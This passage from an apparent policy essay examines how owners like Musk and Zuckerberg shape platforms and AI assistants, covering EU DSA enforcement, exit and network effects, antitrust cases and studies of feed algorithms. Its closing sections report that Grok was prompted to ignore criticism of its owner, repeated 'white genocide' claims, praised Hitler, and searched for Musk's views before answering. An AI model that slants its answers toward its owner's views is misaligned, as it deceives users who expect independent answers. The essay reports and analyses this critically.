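
The same reasoning would probably cover Zuckerberg. It fits Page and Brin less well, since neither controls Alphabet alone or runs it.

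It is less clear whose turnover the 6% ceiling is based on. The Commission at first treated SpaceX, Neuralink and The Boring Company as part of the provider, but left them out of its final decision. Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reported that the fine was not based on the revenue of Musk's other businesses. However, the Justice Department quotes a passage in which the turnover of everything Musk controls is one of two possible bases for the ceiling. The most likely explanation is that the €120 million fine was below the ceiling on either basis. Leaving out SpaceX's revenue would be harder next time, because SpaceX now owns X.

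### Inquiries into content, ranking and Grok

The 2025 fine did not cover the parts of the original investigation concerning illegal content and the manipulation of information. Those parts were still open in January 2026, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026).

On 26 January the Commission extended that investigation to the risks of X's recommender systems, including its switch to a Grok-based model for choosing posts (The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*). It also opened a new case on Grok itself. X users could ask Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and these requests produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The DSA requires a service to carry out a separate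 risk assessment before it launches a feature with a critical effect on its risks, and the Commission is examining whether X did so. The Commission had not announced a decision by early December.

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's "For You" feed, which shows users more of whatever they have interacted with, including videos about sadness or body image. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the Commission faulted both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures against it, and that the finding matters for other large platforms with similar feeds. The Commission did not have to show that anyone at TikTok wanted to harm users, so if the finding stands, regulators could challenge a feed for its effects without proving the owner's motives.

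### An owner who orders a boost

Suppose an owner tells engineers to show the owner's posts to twice as many people, and to tell nobody.

The company would most clearly breach its duty to describe the main factors behind a feed, although it could argue that a special setting for one account is not a "main" factor. If the posts were about politics, its risk assessment would also have to consider the effect on elections and public debate. Users whose posts were pushed down by the boost would not be entitled to an explanation, because the law requires one only when a platform demotes a post for breaking its rules. Switching to the alternative feed without profiling might not remove the boost, because a boost that is the same for every user involves no profiling.

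An owner who disclosed the boost would be in a much stronger legal position, because the DSA does not forbid favouritism as such. The company could publish the setting, assess the risk as small and wait for the Commission to challenge that assessment.

A secret boost would be hard to find. An auditor might miss a few lines of code among thousands of changes, and the company chooses and pays the auditor. The Commission can demand explanations and inspect algorithms, but needs a reason to look. Researchers could compare what many users see, which is why X's ban on scraping mattered so much. The engineers who made the change would know most, and the Commission has run an anonymous channel for insider tips since 2024.

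If the Commission proved a breach, the fine would be large for most companies but small for the owner. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion. An owner with 42.4% of the equity, which is Musk's stake in SpaceX without his options and restricted shares, would bear about $509 million of that. Musk's stake was worth about $750 billion at SpaceX's listing value, so he would lose less than 0.07% of it, equivalent to $68 for someone with $100,000. The actual fine of €120 million, or about $137 million, would be equivalent to $18 even if he paid it all himself. Zuckerberg could lose more. Meta's turnover was about $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be $12 billion and his part of it about $1.6 billion, or 0.8% of his stake.

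The chance of escaping detection lowers the expected cost further. If the owner of the $20 billion company thought there was a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine, the boost's expected cost would be about $51 million, and an owner who valued the extra influence at more than that would go ahead. Keeping the boost after losing the case would be less attractive, since daily penalties could reach $2.7 million, or about $1 billion a year. The DSA is therefore better at stopping a practice the Commission has proved than at deterring one it may never find.

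### Duties on AI developers

The DSA covers Grok because X has built it into a social network, but the law fits a separate assistant such as Claude less well. Lawmakers have written other rules for companies that develop AI models, mostly about dangerous capabilities.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply to | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, generally those trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Large developers, on similar thresholds |
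| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce risks, publish a summary of training data | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Reporting incidents | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
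| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblowers | General EU protection covers reports of breaches | Protects staff who work on serious safety risks; requires an anonymous internal channel | No section of its own |

The California law makes some of the companies' own promises enforceable. A large developer that weakens its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A new owner could still loosen the standards, but would have to disclose the change. The $1 million penalty is a weak deterrent, since it is 0.005% of a $20 billion turnover, while the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of turnover.

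An owner who ordered an assistant to praise the owner's businesses would probably break none of these laws. None requires developers to publish their system prompts; xAI began publishing Grok's voluntarily in May 2025. California's whistleblower rules would not protect an engineer who exposed the order, because they cover only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and violations of the law that contains the rules.

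The EU comes somewhat closer. Its code of practice for AI developers lists harmful manipulation among the risks they should assess, which might cover an assistant that steered millions of people towards its owner's opinions. But the code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the manipulation risk.

### Objections and replies

Vergnolle's study of X supports the complaint that these laws produce paperwork. X filed three yearly risk reports without mentioning Grok, and in one of them it classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Audits may not help much. X cited its independent audit to defend its advertising archive, which the Commission then found in breach. X also complained that using its risk reports as evidence encourages companies to admit less. It has a point, and regulators would need to punish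 omissions more heavily than admissions to remove that incentive. The Grok case gives the Commission an opportunity to do so.

Duties that let outsiders examine a platform themselves have a better record. Fabbri notes that most of the findings against X rested on evidence that independent researchers could reproduce, such as how long a search takes.

Staff of the US House Judiciary Committee (2025) called the DSA a censorship tool, and the committee's Republicans later called the reasons for the fine a pretext for censorship, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe’s €120 Million X Decision*. This is a weak criticism of the X decision, because correcting the three breaches would not require X to remove any post, and researcher access would help people check whether a government had pressed X to hide something.

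The objection is stronger against the duty to reduce risks to public debate. A platform that wants to avoid a fine may guess which opinions officials dislike and demote them. Users can limit the damage by demanding reasons and appealing, but only if they notice the demotion. The Commission is also a political body, and it kept the X decision secret until the committee's Republicans released it in January 2026. The Commission published its own version in May (MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026)).

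American courts might not accept even the milder duties. X challenged a California law requiring platforms to report how they moderate categories such as hate speech, and in 2024 a federal appeals court held that the law probably violated the First Amendment.

The Justice Department's main complaint is that the EU is reaching beyond its borders. It says the Commission is punishing American companies with no presence in Europe and ignoring the principle that shareholders are not normally liable for what their company does. Companies have been able to comply locally, however. X offered to change its badges in the EU, and Meta's new feed settings were for the Netherlands. The complaint about shareholders is more serious, because limited liability protects every shareholder, and a small investor in X could hardly have prevented the breach. But the Commission pursued the one shareholder who it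 says was making the decisions, using a method that EU competition law has long applied to parent companies.

If the General Court rejects that method, the Commission could still fine X's Irish subsidiary, but the 6% ceiling might then depend on the subsidiary's turnover alone. In that case, an owner could lower the maximum fine by running the service through a company with very little revenue.

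## Competition and the freedom to leave

A regulator has to prove a breach before it can fine an owner, and the fine may cost someone like Musk very little. Users can leave without proving anything, and a platform that nobody uses gives its owner no influence. Some people therefore think that private control matters only where leaving is hard, and that lawmakers should make leaving easier instead of supervising owners.

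The usual terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Exit can fail to improve an organisation, although economists tend to trust it. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service had moved to lorries, so the railway lost its most effective critics, and public money covered its losses. Something similar could happen on a platform if the users who most dislike a new rule leave first and the owner can afford to lose them.

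### Why ten friends stay put

A network effect makes a service more valuable to each user as more people join. Suppose ten friends use a service, and each values it at $2 a month for every other friend on it, or $18 in total. A better service would be worth $3 per friend. If all ten moved, each would get $27 of value a month, but someone who moved alone would find no friends there and lose the whole $18.

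Once *k* friends have moved, the next one gains by following if

3*k* > 2(9 − *k*),

which first happens when *k* is 4. The fifth person to move gets $12 instead of $10, and the rest soon follow. The first four all lose money when they move, so each would rather wait for someone else to start. A group that moved together would need eight members before all of them were better off at once.

People can keep accounts on both the old platform and the new one, which makes it easier to move early. Keeping both also weakens the pressure on the old platform's owner, who still has some of the users' attention.

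### How many people left X

Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 is the best natural test of whether users can leave a platform, because many objected to the new owner and had other networks to join. The first wave went to Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. The Guardian reported that Mastodon had about 500,000 active users before the purchase, more than 2.5 million in early December 2022 and 1.8 million a month later. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) calls this migration "unfinished" and examines people who kept accounts on both networks.

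Bluesky, which looks and works much more like the old Twitter, did better. It grew from 3 million users when it opened to the public in February 2024 to over 25.9 million that December, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026). Particular events set off some of the growth. *The Rise of Bluesky* (2025) cites press reports about a looming ban on X in Brazil and X's decisions to change its terms of service and let people see posts from users who had blocked them.

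People moved much as the ten friends would. Quelle and colleagues (2025) followed 300,000 academics on X and found that 18% had moved to Bluesky by early 2025. Academics were much more likely to move when people they followed had moved than when their own followers had. Those who rebuilt more of their old network on Bluesky also stayed more active there. More than four in five had not moved, even though academics are probably among the easier groups to move, since they know each other and many disliked Musk's politics.

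X's largest rival is Threads, which Meta launched in 2023. Threads avoided much of the coordination problem by letting people sign up with their Instagram accounts and immediately follow the same people. In January 2026 the data company Similarweb estimated that Threads had about 142 million daily users on phones and X had 125 million, although X was far ahead on the web. Many people who left Musk's network therefore joined one that Zuckerberg controls. Competition let them choose between controllers, but Threads could become an alternative so quickly only because Meta already owned a huge network.

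Advertisers can hurt an owner faster than users can, because a few hundred large companies supply much of the revenue. Many stopped buying ads on X after Musk bought the company, and more left in November 2023, when he endorsed an antisemitic post. In August 2024 X sued an advertisers' federation and several companies, accusing them of an illegal boycott, and within days the federation closed the group at the centre of the case. Some advertisers then came back, and Jasmine Enberg, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, thought fear of legal or financial reprisals was part of the reason. In March 2025 Emarketer forecast that X's advertising revenue would grow that year for the first time since the purchase, to about $2.3 billion, compared with $4.5 billion in 2021.

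X lost a large part of its revenue, but Musk kept the company and most of his new rules. His own fortune could cover the losses, as the treasury had covered those of the Nigerian railway. A chief executive without a controlling stake would probably have lost the job.

### What people would accept to quit

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, used real payments to measure how far people use social media only because others do. They asked American college students what it would take for them to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first on their own and then along with other students. In the 2023 version of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues reported these averages:

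| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user wanted to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount a user would pay for everyone, including themselves, to quit | $28 | $10 |
| Amount a non-user would pay for others to quit | $67 | $39 |

By the usual measure, the $59 shows that TikTok benefits its users. But when the study accounts for the harm of being left out, it finds that many active users would prefer that the app did not exist. This result is stronger than the example of the ten friends, who liked the service they were on.

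The participants were students, whose social lives depend unusually heavily on these apps, and four weeks is a short time. But habit may make people overstate what an app is worth to them. When the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, the participants asked for less money to stay off it afterwards than they had before the break.

The amounts that non-users would pay matter to the argument about exit because these people had already left a platform or never joined it, and they were still willing to pay for other people to stop using it.

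Someone who quits a platform still lives among people who use it. A teenager without Instagram, for example, may have classmates who plan their weekends on it. The Guardian stopped posting on X in November 2024, but its reporters still used the site to gather news. If owners can change what users believe, leaving spares a person the owner's feed but doesn't reduce its effects on everyone else. Leaving is therefore a much better remedy for a bad product than for political influence.

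### Taking your contacts with you

Data portability gives users a copy of their information that they can take to another service. EU law has included this right since 2018. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates very large platforms that businesses rely on to reach customers, also requires those platforms to give users continuous, real-time access to their data. Portability is useful for moving photographs or a list of favourite songs, but it does little for a group of ten friends, because a copy of one person's old conversations does not bring the other nine along.

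Interoperability lets users of one service reach users of another, as people on different phone networks can call each other. This removes most of what keeps users from leaving. If the new service could exchange messages with the old one, the first friend to move could still reach all nine others and would gain up to $9 a month instead of losing $18.

The DMA requires interoperability only for messaging, not for social networks, and the European Commission decided in 2024 that X was not important enough to businesses to come under the DMA at all. In November 2025 Meta announced that WhatsApp users in Europe would be able to chat with people on two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket. Two better-known rivals, Signal and Threema, had already refused to connect because they thought it would weaken their users' privacy. Where interoperability isn't practical and people depend on a service, the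 stronger alternative is a utility-style duty to serve them fairly.

Open protocols build in connections between services from the start. *MurkySky* (2025) explains that Mastodon consists of separately managed servers that communicate through shared standards, while Bluesky gives everyone a single Twitter-like service and keeps the decentralised part in the underlying protocol. A Mastodon user who dislikes the person running a server can move to another and keep their followers. Bluesky's protocol also lets people move their accounts, but nearly all of them stay on the company's own servers. He and colleagues (2023) tracked 136,009 people who moved from Twitter to Mastodon and found that they also drifted towards a few big servers. Open networks still restrain an owner somewhat, since users could leave quickly if the owner did something outrageous. However, they offer less privacy, because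 many outsiders can see data that a closed network would keep to itself, such as users' block lists (*MurkySky*, 2025).

### Choosing who ranks the feed

In 2020, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and several co-authors proposed "middleware", software that would let users stay on a platform but replace its ranking of posts. Users would choose an outside company, newspaper or charity to order or label the posts in their feeds. Facebook would still store the posts and connect people, but Zuckerberg would no longer decide what most of them saw first.

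This approach suits the problem of private control unusually well because it takes power from the owner without giving it to a regulator, and the ten friends can all stay where they are. Bluesky already offers a version, letting anyone publish a feed that others can subscribe to. During the 2024 US election campaign, researchers reordered volunteers' X feeds with a browser extension, so middleware can work to some extent without the owner's help.

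Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar, supports the idea but points out several unsolved problems. It is unclear who would pay the middleware companies. Each would need to moderate posts in many languages, which is expensive to do well and wasteful for every company to repeat. And to rank a user's feed, a company would have to read posts that the user's friends may have shared only with friends, although those friends never agreed to let the company see them.

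It is also unclear how many people would choose an outside feed. If 5% of users did, the owner would still rank posts for the other 95%, including most of the 5%'s neighbours and fellow voters. Lawmakers could make everyone choose a feed from a list when they open the app, but experience with search engines suggests that even this might not change much.

### The American cases against Google and Meta

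Google had 89% of general searches, and nearly 95% on mobile devices, when Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) summarises the findings. Google paid browser and phone companies to make it their default search engine, including $20 billion to Apple in 2022, and half of all searches went through defaults covered by its contracts. Users could switch to a rival by typing another address into a browser, but Mehta found that "they rarely do". Because rivals had few users, they also had too little data to improve.

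Google replies that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square" and that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it was best, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. An experiment by Allcott and other colleagues (2025) partly supports both sides. When the researchers made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. But when they paid people to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it. Many people whose default they switched to Bing also never switched back. People seem to stay with Google because they think it is better and rarely check whether it is.

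In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and the government has not appealed the decision. He banned exclusive contracts but lets Google pay to be the default search engine if partners can change the default every year. Google must also give qualifying competitors some of its search data, and supply them with search results for five years. A competitor can use Google's results for at most 40% of its queries in the first year, and the limit then falls so that competitors have a reason to produce their own results.

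These remedies took effect on 3 February 2026. By May, Google had not yet had to hand over any data because the committee overseeing the process had not settled the licence terms or privacy safeguards, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026). Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported that the two sides were still arguing in late October about how to carry out the order.

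Google is appealing against the ruling, and the government wants the appeals court to reconsider whether to ban default payments. Mehta accepted that the payments might make his other remedies less effective, but he feared that a ban would harm the companies that receive them. He said he would reconsider if competition did not recover. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a group of economists, lawyers and technologists told the appeals court that the remedy falls short because the payments continue. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

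Google also lost a case about the technology that sells advertising on other companies' websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema declined in September 2026 to break up that business, calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. She thought AI might transform the industry before a long break-up was finished. The Department of Justice (2026) announced that Google must instead connect its tools to rivals' products, share data and stop favouring itself in auctions. These changes could help news sites earn more, but they do not affect how Google ranks them.

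The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta in 2020 to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025, finding that the company no longer had a monopoly because apps such as TikTok and YouTube compete with it. In October 2026, the FTC asked an appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

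Meta argues in its defence that posts by friends now make up less than 15% of what people see on Facebook and 5% on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). If so, network effects do less to keep people on these platforms than they used to. Someone who watches strangers' videos on Instagram can switch to TikTok without persuading any friends to move. But the same figures suggest that Meta's algorithm, and so ultimately Zuckerberg, determines more of what people see than when friends supplied most of it.

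American enforcers have failed in all three attempts to break up a large technology company, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

A break-up would not necessarily end a founder's control either. Companies often separate a business by giving their shareholders stock in it. If Meta separated Instagram this way and gave it the same share structure, Zuckerberg would have 61% of the votes at both companies. After the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller owned about a quarter of each successor company. A court that wanted to end a founder's control of the new company would have to order its sale to someone else or forbid unequal voting rights in it.

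### AI assistants

Network effects are mostly absent from AI assistants, since none of the ten friends needs the others in order to change chatbots.

Usage in 2026 is still very concentrated by some measures. The marketing firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of website and app sessions across six assistants in September (EconoTimes, 2026, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*). That share alone would put the concentration index used for media owners above 6,500. Yet ChatGPT's market share had fallen below 50% for the first time by June, as Gemini gained (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). Similarweb also found ChatGPT's share of visits sliding as Meta AI, Claude, Grok and Perplexity grew (Constantin, 2026, *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*).

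These figures probably count different things. Suppose 100 people each use ChatGPT 20 times a week. Together they also have 120 accounts with other assistants, and they use each of those four times a week. ChatGPT then has 45% of the accounts but 81% of the sessions. In such a market most people have already tried an alternative, which makes leaving easy, but they still get most of their answers from one company.

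Users have shown that they can leave quickly. In late February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the Pentagon. The next day Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the previous day's rate, according to the data firm Sensor Tower, and Claude soon became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Within days OpenAI added limits on surveillance to the contract. Employees and journalists had also objected, and their objections and the users' departures seem to have worked together in a way that objections and departures did not at X.

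People who want to avoid every large developer can also use open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. The original developer cannot change a downloaded copy or switch it off, which protects users more than any promise from a company's trustees could. These models are usually some months behind the best ones, and they still reflect the choices of whoever trained them. Prices for a given level of ability also fall several-fold each year, so a user who leaves the market leader can get something nearly as good for little money.

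Other things make leaving harder, including the history that an assistant stores about its user. Data is easier to move here than on a social network, because that history belongs to one person, who can export it or ask the old assistant for a summary to give to the new one. Some things would not carry over, such as links to an employer's files and software.

Default placement may matter more. Google can put Gemini on Android phones, SpaceX puts Grok inside X, and Apple agreed in January 2026 to base the next version of Siri on Gemini. Meta barred rival general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp the same month, although Italy's competition authority had ordered it to suspend the ban and the European Commission had opened an investigation. Mehta extended his order to AI products so that Google could not use the kind of contracts for Gemini that it had used for search. He also thought AI companies,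 unlike existing search engines, had enough money to compete with Google for default deals. That may be true of OpenAI, but a small company with a good assistant would struggle to outbid Google.

Few companies can build a leading assistant. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most of the cloud computing that a newcomer would need to rent. Users can switch easily between today's assistants, but their choice depends on a handful of developers continuing to compete.

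The freedom to leave also restrains owners only when people notice a change. The Pentagon contract was front-page news. But if an owner had an assistant give slightly more favorable answers about the owner's companies, most users would never compare those answers with a rival's and would have no reason to leave.

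## Whether an owner changes what people see and think

Users cannot leave a platform over a change they never notice, so outsiders have to measure what owners do. To show that an owner sways the public, researchers would have to establish that the owner changed the rules, that the new rules altered what people saw, and that this changed their opinions. People often treat proof of one as proof of all three. For example, Musk changed Twitter's rules when he started selling blue badges, but that alone does not show that anyone's feed changed or that anyone voted differently.

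This evidence matters most to people who do not share Pettit's view that unchecked power is wrong even when nobody uses it.

### Musk's own posts

On 12 February 2023, the night of the Super Bowl, a post by Musk drew fewer views than one by President Biden. The newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers then changed the code to boost Musk's posts. Musk denied it, although he had announced changes to the algorithm on 9 February and called them the company's top priority on 13 February.

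Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024), in *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, compared Musk's and Biden's Twitter accounts in February 2023. From 13 to 16 February, views of Musk's posts rose far above their level in the first week of the month, while views of Biden's did not. The proportion of Musk's viewers who liked or replied to a post stayed the same. Unusually good posts should have raised that proportion, so it is more likely that the algorithm showed ordinary posts to more people. The effect also spread beyond Twitter, as words from Musk's posts became 62% more common in Facebook posts about him over the following days, and 70% more common on Instagram.

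Smitha Milli and colleagues happened to be collecting people's feeds at the time. Between 11 and 27 February, they saved the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Americans at the same moments, so they could compare the two for each person. Their paper, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), found that the algorithm amplified Musk far more than any other account.

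Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed these feeds. Because most participants leaned left, the researchers matched 188 left-leaning users with 188 right-leaning ones. Musk's posts reached 94 of these 376 people in the chronological feeds and 179 in the ranked feeds. Biden's official account came second in both, reaching 74 people in the chronological feeds and 68 in the ranked ones. The New York Times reached 56 and 23.

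Right-leaning accounts as a group also did better in the ranked feeds. They appeared in Democrats' feeds about twice as often as the accounts those Democrats followed would predict. But this advantage disappeared when Efstratiou and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, including how often an account's posts stirred up conflict, whether Twitter had verified it, and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it since buying the company. Musk's attention had the strongest positive association with reach, and an account he had interacted with reached, on average, 1.5 more of the 376 people in the ranked feed. Left-leaning accounts still did worse in the ranked feeds after the same adjustments.

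This result does not rule out the owner's influence. Musk had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice the 48 expected by chance, and with 28 left-leaning ones, about half the expected number. If his attention is one of the ways his politics gets into the feed, adjusting for it removes part of the effect people want to measure. But Musk may have replied to accounts that were already on the rise, and Efstratiou and colleagues describe their findings as not necessarily causal. Their study period also includes the four days when views of Musk's posts jumped, so the figure of 179 may partly reflect a brief episode.

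The February evidence is nonetheless fairly strong. For at least a few days, the platform showed its owner's posts to far more people than it had the week before, and the posts' popularity does not explain the increase.

### A tilt older than Musk

The feed's general political lean is harder to attribute to Musk. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016 and kept a random group of users on the chronological one. Twitter researchers, working with academics, later compared the two groups, which together covered nearly two million accounts. They found that the ranked feed amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. Nobody accused Twitter's management of wanting this, so an algorithm that rewards reactions can apparently favour one side unintentionally.

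Studies from after Musk's purchase cannot easily show whether the tilt grew under him. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) found that engagement with contentious accounts rose sharply after he took over, and more than engagement with users in general. But users changed too. Pleased conservatives may have posted and liked more, while some liberals went to Mastodon, and the study cannot separate these reactions from a change in the algorithm.

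Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 test accounts on X during the 2024 US election so that users' own behaviour would not affect the results. Thirty accounts followed nobody, as a new user's would, and their feeds leaned right. Accounts that followed one party's politicians and sympathetic media saw more of that side. The test began after Musk endorsed Trump that July, so it has no baseline from before the endorsement. Two Australian researchers, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, compared the periods before and after it. They found that views of Musk's own posts more than doubled from about the time of the endorsement, although public interest in him would probably have risen anyway once he joined a presidential campaign.

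X has also published part of its code, but the release is incomplete. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 version backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where the code depends on something X did not release. For example, the code has 30 weights for how much each kind of predicted engagement, such as a reply, should count, but all are published as zero and X sets the real values elsewhere. The prompts that Grok uses to label posts as "spam" or "low quality" are also missing. Grok can also label a post's politics as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for statistics. Nothing in the release contradicts this, but outsiders cannot see what X's unpublished systems do with the label.

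The code Twitter published in March 2023 included a rule from Musk's time as owner that multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for people who followed them and by two for people who did not. Yet Efstratiou and colleagues found no gain in visibility for subscribers in February 2023. The boost may have been off at the time, or other parts of the system may have cancelled it out, so the code alone is poor evidence of what people see.

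### Switching the algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on opinions in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid American X users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had already been using the ranked feed. The experiment therefore switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others, and compared each group with people who kept the same feed.

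The table shows the differences in percentage points.

| Participant's view | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |

Only the changes in the middle column are statistically distinguishable from zero, and even those are imprecise. The true effect on views of the Trump investigations could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 points. Republicans and independents account for most of the movement. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

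Gauthier and colleagues think the effect is lopsided because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Conservative posts made up a slightly larger share of political content in the ranked feed, while posts from news organisations fell from 27% of the feed to 11%. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and turning the algorithm off does not undo those follows. A chronological feed would then show them 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it would show people who had never switched. Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed differ from everyone else in some way that the survey did not measure.

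This explanation would also help account for the best-known contrary evidence. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users from ranked to chronological feeds for three months and found no detectable change in their political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also found no detectable change. All of these participants had already spent years on feeds that Meta's algorithm had shaped. Switching the algorithm off had no effect on X either, so Meta's results do not rule out an effect when people first start using one. But Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 also differed in their content and users, and Gauthier and colleagues say that other platforms still need a switch-on test. Critics of the Meta studies add that the company temporarily changed its feed around the election to limit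 misinformation, so the researchers were not comparing the chronological feed with Facebook's usual one.

Researchers have also changed feeds without asking the platforms. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to reorder Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election, in a trial of 9,386 people. They tested five alternative algorithms, which added news or promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the algorithms narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no effect on news knowledge or support for political violence. An earlier test on X with the same technique changed people's feelings by about 2 degrees in ten days.

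Effects of this size could matter in a close election. If a platform reaches 20% of voters and a new ranking rule persuades 1% of them to switch parties, 0.2% of the electorate switches and the gap between two candidates changes by 0.4 points. This example may overstate the effect, because seven weeks of exposure to X's algorithm did not change partisanship.

Neither the X experiment nor the February 2023 feeds isolate what Musk intended. Gauthier and colleagues compared his ranked feed with a chronological one, but measuring the effect of ownership would require comparing it with the ranked feed another owner would have run. Musk may have inherited much of the tilt, since Twitter's algorithm favoured the right before he took over. The experiment also took place about a year before he endorsed Trump. Efstratiou and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the owner because they studied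 his own account, but they measured who saw his posts, not whether anyone believed them.

### Steering Grok

An owner's influence is easier to trace in an AI assistant, because a company can change millions of answers by editing a few sentences of the system prompt. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. In May, an employee added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated such claims in public until xAI removed the passage.

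That summer Musk intervened openly. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. In early July xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness, then restored an earlier version of it on 15 July.

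When asked to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Grok answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer became low fertility rates, which he often warns about, according to WUSF (2025).

The New York Times tested the effect of these edits by running Grok with the system prompts xAI had used at different dates and asking each version the same 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, mostly on government and the economy, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). A version sold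 to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers. This is much better evidence than any before-and-after study of X, because the reporters could run the old prompts. It leaves little doubt that xAI's edits changed what Grok told people, though not always in the direction Musk wanted.

The owner's opinions can also reach users without an order from anyone. Grok 4, released that July, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering, for example when asked which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Its system prompt did not tell it to do this. Willison (2025), a programmer who had reproduced the behaviour, quoted xAI's explanation that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but was built by xAI, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said.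 In tests by the news agency AFP, published by Space Daily, Grok looked up Musk's views on certain questions but not on most. xAI then instructed it to base its answers on independent analysis and not on Musk's stated beliefs.

### Grok and its rivals in 2026

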